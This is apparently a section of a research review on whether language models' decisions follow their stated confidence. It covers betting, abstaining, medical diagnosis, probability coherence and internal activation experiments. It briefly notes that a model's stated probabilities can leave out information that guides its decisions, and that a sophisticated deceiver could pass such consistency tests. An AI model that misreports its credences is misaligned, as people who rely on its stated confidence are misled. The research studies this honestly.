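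Learning from the market's odds could have justified smaller bets, but not bets on the other side, because a model that moves only part of the way towards the market price should still bet in the same direction. If a model that says 0.8 sees a market price of 0.6, it might lower its credence to 0.7, but it should still bet on "yes", since 0.7 is above 0.6. The errors were also not random. The direction of a model's bets when it was maximising money correlated at about 0.9 with the direction when it was maximising the logarithm of money, which makes large losses count for more. This suggests that something other than the confidence Pal and colleagues had measured was consistently guiding the bets.

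The other two tests were easier to pass, because they required only that a model's behaviour vary with its confidence. In one, a model could look up the answer to a trivia question if it was unsure. In the other, a user told the model that its answer was wrong. Models generally searched more and gave in more when they were less confident, but the relationship was only moderate, and for searching it was close to zero in a few cases.

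*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a still clearer failure in models that could either answer a question or abstain. A right answer earned 1 point, abstaining earned nothing, and a wrong answer lost λ points, with λ set as high as 100. A model with confidence c should therefore answer only if c is at least λ/(1 + λ), which is about 0.91 when λ is 10 and 0.99 when λ is 100. The models almost never abstained, however large the penalty.

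On a very hard set of exam questions, DeepSeek V3.2 reported an average confidence of about 0.85. At that confidence, if a wrong answer carries a penalty of 10 points, the expected score from answering is 0.85 − 0.15 × 10 = −0.65 points. When penalties were 10 or more, only 18% of the model's decisions about whether to answer were right given its stated confidence. Telling models to use their confidence to decide whether to answer made almost no difference. They lost far fewer points when Wang and colleagues made the decision for them by applying this formula to their stated confidence.

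### What the stated probability leaves out

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) found results between these extremes in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, using tests that don't require knowing what a model values. They gave four models 200 cases from each of four medical tasks, which concerned heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in children. Each model gave the probability of a condition in one conversation, and in another it diagnosed the condition, ruled it out or declined to decide.

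The main test relies on the fact that an honestly reported credence should reflect everything the model knows about the outcome. Suppose a model gives each of a hundred patients a 0.3 probability of having a disease, and diagnoses twenty of them with it. If those twenty have the disease more often than the other eighty, the model's decisions contain information that its stated probability left out. The decisions contained such information in all 16 combinations of model and task.

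A model's decision usually added little information to its stated probability. Using both reduced the error in predicting who was ill by an average of 5% for GPT-5 with high reasoning and for DeepSeek R1, 6% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and 15% for Llama 4 Scout. The reduction also varied by task, averaging 16% for heart disease and 2% for fever.

The other test is whether a model's choices shift steadily towards actions that suit the disease as the probability it states for the disease rises. The shift was clear in 9 of the 16 combinations. Six more were compatible with a weaker version of it, and only Llama on fever clearly failed the test.

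Yamin and colleagues don't need to know a model's utilities because they assume that these depend only on the action and on whether the patient is ill. Without this assumption, any behaviour would fit some set of values. But a doctor might reasonably diagnose older patients more readily, because a missed diagnosis would harm them more. If the doctor also underestimated how often older patients were ill, the decisions would carry information about who was ill beyond that in the reported probabilities, even if those reports were sincere. A model could fail the test for the same reason. Passing doesn't prove belief either, since a sufficiently sophisticated deceiver could pass.

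### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of models. Pal and colleagues mostly tested older or smaller ones, and Smolin and Wilder also found that weaker models were less consistent. But capability does not explain everything, since Gemini 2.5 Pro was no better than the small open models at deciding when to give in to a user. Across the seven models, consistency was moderately correlated with task performance (0.51 on average) but hardly at all with calibration (0.17). A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the answers it gives a probability of 0.7 are right. With only seven models, these correlations are rough.

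The tasks also differed. Both experiments included DeepSeek V3.2. In Smolin and Wilder's, it had to decide about a patient or a player, and a credence of between 0.05 and 0.33 was enough for it to act. In Wang and colleagues', it had to judge its own answer, and at high penalties it needed a confidence above 0.9 to go ahead. A model with a strong habit of answering questions will do badly on the second task even if it handles the first well.

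Models can abstain in line with their confidence when the prompt makes it easy. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave models 1000 multiple-choice questions, first without and then with the option of not answering. The second prompt included a warning that some questions might have no correct answer, and the sentence "It's better to be safe than sorry". In the four models they analysed, confidence measured in the first round was a good predictor of which questions the models declined in the second. The models also followed explicit instructions to abstain below a given level of confidence. Wang and colleagues' models had to work out that level from a penalty, which may be where they failed. But Kumaran and colleagues left out a fifth model because it abstained on only 4% of questions, so the tendency to answer rather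 than abstain appeared in their study too.

The largest difference may be in how researchers measured consistency. Suppose a model accepts bets at 2 to 1 only when its credence is above 0.6, although any credence above 0.333 would justify accepting. Smolin and Wilder's main test could give it a perfect score, because its credence predicts exactly which bets it will take. A test that compares each choice with the best choice given the model's credence would count every refusal between 0.333 and 0.6 as a failure. Both results would be correct, because the model's choices depend on something like a credence but it uses that credence badly. The distinction matters less for the strongest models, because their switching points were also close to the ones the prompts called for.

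The results of Yamin and colleagues are consistent with this. They compared decisions with a single stated probability, which imperfectly measures whatever number underlies the answers. Smolin and Wilder ran a similar check using the number they had inferred from all 16 answers, and found that the decisions of highly capable models contained little information about the outcome beyond that number.

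Pal and colleagues suggest two explanations for their findings. Their methods may have failed to measure the confidence the models act on, or the models may have no fixed confidence to measure. Smolin and Wilder's results make the second explanation less likely for strong models, at least when the question is about a single fact about a patient or a game. For weaker models, both explanations may be partly right.

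### Probabilities that don't fit together

A model can act on each of its credences even when they are inconsistent with each other. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) looked for such inconsistencies by asking 15 models about the next day's return on various shares. In one case, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 that the return would be in a range just below zero, 0.3833 that it would be in a range just above zero, and 0.8167 that it would be in either range. The last probability should be the sum of the first two, 0.7833.

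A bettor could exploit the difference by buying a ticket on each of the two narrow ranges and selling the model a ticket on the combined range, all at the model's prices and with a payout of 1. Any payout the bettor owed on the combined range would be covered by a payout on one of the narrow ranges, so they would keep a profit of about 0.033 whatever the outcome. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. The guaranteed profit per unit staked measures how incoherent the probabilities are.

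The average profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2, although the two models' forecasts were fairly similar in accuracy. Irrelevant details in the prompt could make the profit ten times larger. Andrews and Sarkar mostly asked each question in a separate conversation. This probably matters, because *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) also found frequent violations of the rules of probability across conversations, but found that stronger models were mostly coherent within a single conversation.

 

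If a model's credences belong partly to individual conversations, some of this incoherence comes from differences between separate runs of the model rather than inconsistency within a single run.

Credences should also change correctly in response to new evidence. Suppose Ines gives the dam a 0.1 chance of failing, then sees a crack that is three times as likely to appear in a dam that will fail as in one that won't. By Bayes' theorem, her odds should rise from 1:9 to 3:9, a credence of 0.25. In *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) compared several ways for language models to take in evidence. Some produced nearly Bayesian updates, while others appeared to follow a learned rule of thumb. Surprisingly, the rules of thumb often led to better performance on the task.

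Chen and colleagues conclude that the models' assumptions about the world are wrong, so calculating exactly from those assumptions gives poor results. If Ines wrongly thought the crack was nine times as likely in a failing dam as in a sound one, Bayes' theorem would put her probability that the dam is failing at 0.5. If she tended to discount dramatic evidence, she might end up closer to 0.25. A model that departs from Bayes' theorem is therefore not necessarily handling evidence badly.

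None of this contradicts Smolin and Wilder's findings, because they asked about only one proposition per case. In one of the Werewolf games, exactly two of the eight players are werewolves, so a player's credences that each of the eight is a werewolf should add up to 2. A model could act sensibly on each credence even if they added up to 3. Yamin and colleagues tested whether models' credences fit their actions and whether the credences fit one another, and found that models that did well on one test did not necessarily do well on the other.

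### Do internal representations of belief drive action?

A number inferred from behaviour may not correspond to anything inside the model. Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, looked for internal states that guide a model's answers. They gave Llama-3 70B and Gemma-3 27B questions that contained a conflict. For example, one prompt cites a source for the claim that the capital of France is New York, then asks what the capital is. The models reasoned before giving a final answer.

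Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues measured how strongly each candidate answer is present during a model's reasoning. They copied the model's internal activity, one point at a time, into a separate run, where it replaced the "x" in "Sure, I'll tell you about x". If the model then started talking about Paris, for example, they counted the activity as containing Paris. The "dominance" of Paris is the share of points at which this happens. The candidate with the higher dominance tended to be the final answer. When they artificially strengthened one candidate inside the model, they steered the answer to it in 66.7% to 85.4% of cases.

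These interventions show that the representations help cause the answers, which a correlation could not, but they don't establish that the representations are beliefs. Some prompts instructed the model to treat the user's claims as authoritative. A model following that instruction may represent New York strongly because it is about to say "New York", while still representing Paris as the true capital. Chalmers's point that a system might take different attitudes to the same content applies here. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues deliberately define belief by its role in guiding behaviour, so their definition does not depend on which answer the model holds true.

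Kumaran and colleagues intervened on confidence instead. They measured the difference in Gemma 3 27B's internal activity between 25 questions where it was confident and 25 where it was not, then added or subtracted that difference while the model answered other questions. The model abstained less often when they raised its confidence and more often when they lowered it. But they defined confidence here as the gap between the model's confidence in its best answer and its confidence in abstaining, so the difference they added may have included a tendency not to abstain as well as confidence that the answer was right. The result would be more convincing if the same intervention also changed how much the model would bet on its answers or how often it looked them up.

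### Whose stakes are they?

Ines knows what she would lose in a flood because her own house is in the valley. In most of these experiments, the prompt told the model what was at stake. If the prompt makes a missed case 19 times as bad as a needless test and the model screens the patient, that shows the model can use the figure, but not that it cares about the patient or about points. Similarly, a person playing a board game can weigh risks expertly without wanting the play money.

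Stipulating the stakes helps in measuring credence because it removes much of the uncertainty about utilities, provided that the model accepts those stakes. This is hard to check, since reluctance to bet might come from low credence, risk aversion or state-dependent utility. Matched prompts help because a model that merely dislikes gambling should still follow an equivalent threshold, but they would not reveal a preference that affects all three framings alike.

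In each domain, one of the 16 prompts left the model to judge the stakes. For example, it asked whether to screen the patient without saying how bad either mistake would be. A model that switched to screening at a credence of 0.1 would be acting as if a missed case were nine times as bad as a needless test. This ratio comes closer to what the model itself values, but it might only reflect medical advice in its training data. The diagnoses in Yamin and colleagues' study could likewise reflect either the model's own values or its training data.

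Another approach is to let the model choose its stake. Todasco (2025), in *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy*, set up a fictional market in which models bet made-up coins on how other models would do on 100 maths and logic questions. Bets of at least 40,000 coins were right about 99% of the time, and bets of under 1,000 coins about 74%. The size of a bet was therefore a useful sign of confidence, even though the coins could buy nothing.

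### Decisions over many steps

Nearly all these tests involve a single decision. An agent that works for hours also has to decide what to find out, act on what it learns, and revise its credences as results come in. Smolin and Wilder propose testing models on such tasks next, but there is little evidence so far.

*Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition* (2026) reports an experiment in which models first gathered information and then made a choice. Step-by-step reasoning greatly improved the conclusions they drew from what they had seen, and brought the link between their beliefs and choices closer to the human pattern. It only modestly improved how they chose what to look at. An agent could therefore act reasonably on its credence and still do badly because it never ran the test that would have corrected that credence.

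Agents may also misjudge their own chances of success. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), models predicted whether they would succeed at tasks, and several leading models became more overconfident as they worked through multi-step tasks. Such an agent might continue a costly task because its credence in success is too high, and an observer could easily mistake this for indifference to failure.

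Credences can also change too quickly. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) estimated models' beliefs as the models searched for good results over a series of experiments. A rational agent can't predict which way new evidence will move its beliefs, because if it could, it should already have changed them. The models' updates were partly predictable from their earlier beliefs because they overreacted to new data, and the first results seem to have overwritten most of what they believed at the start. Predictions of such a model's choices from its initial credence and its stakes would often be wrong after a single experiment.
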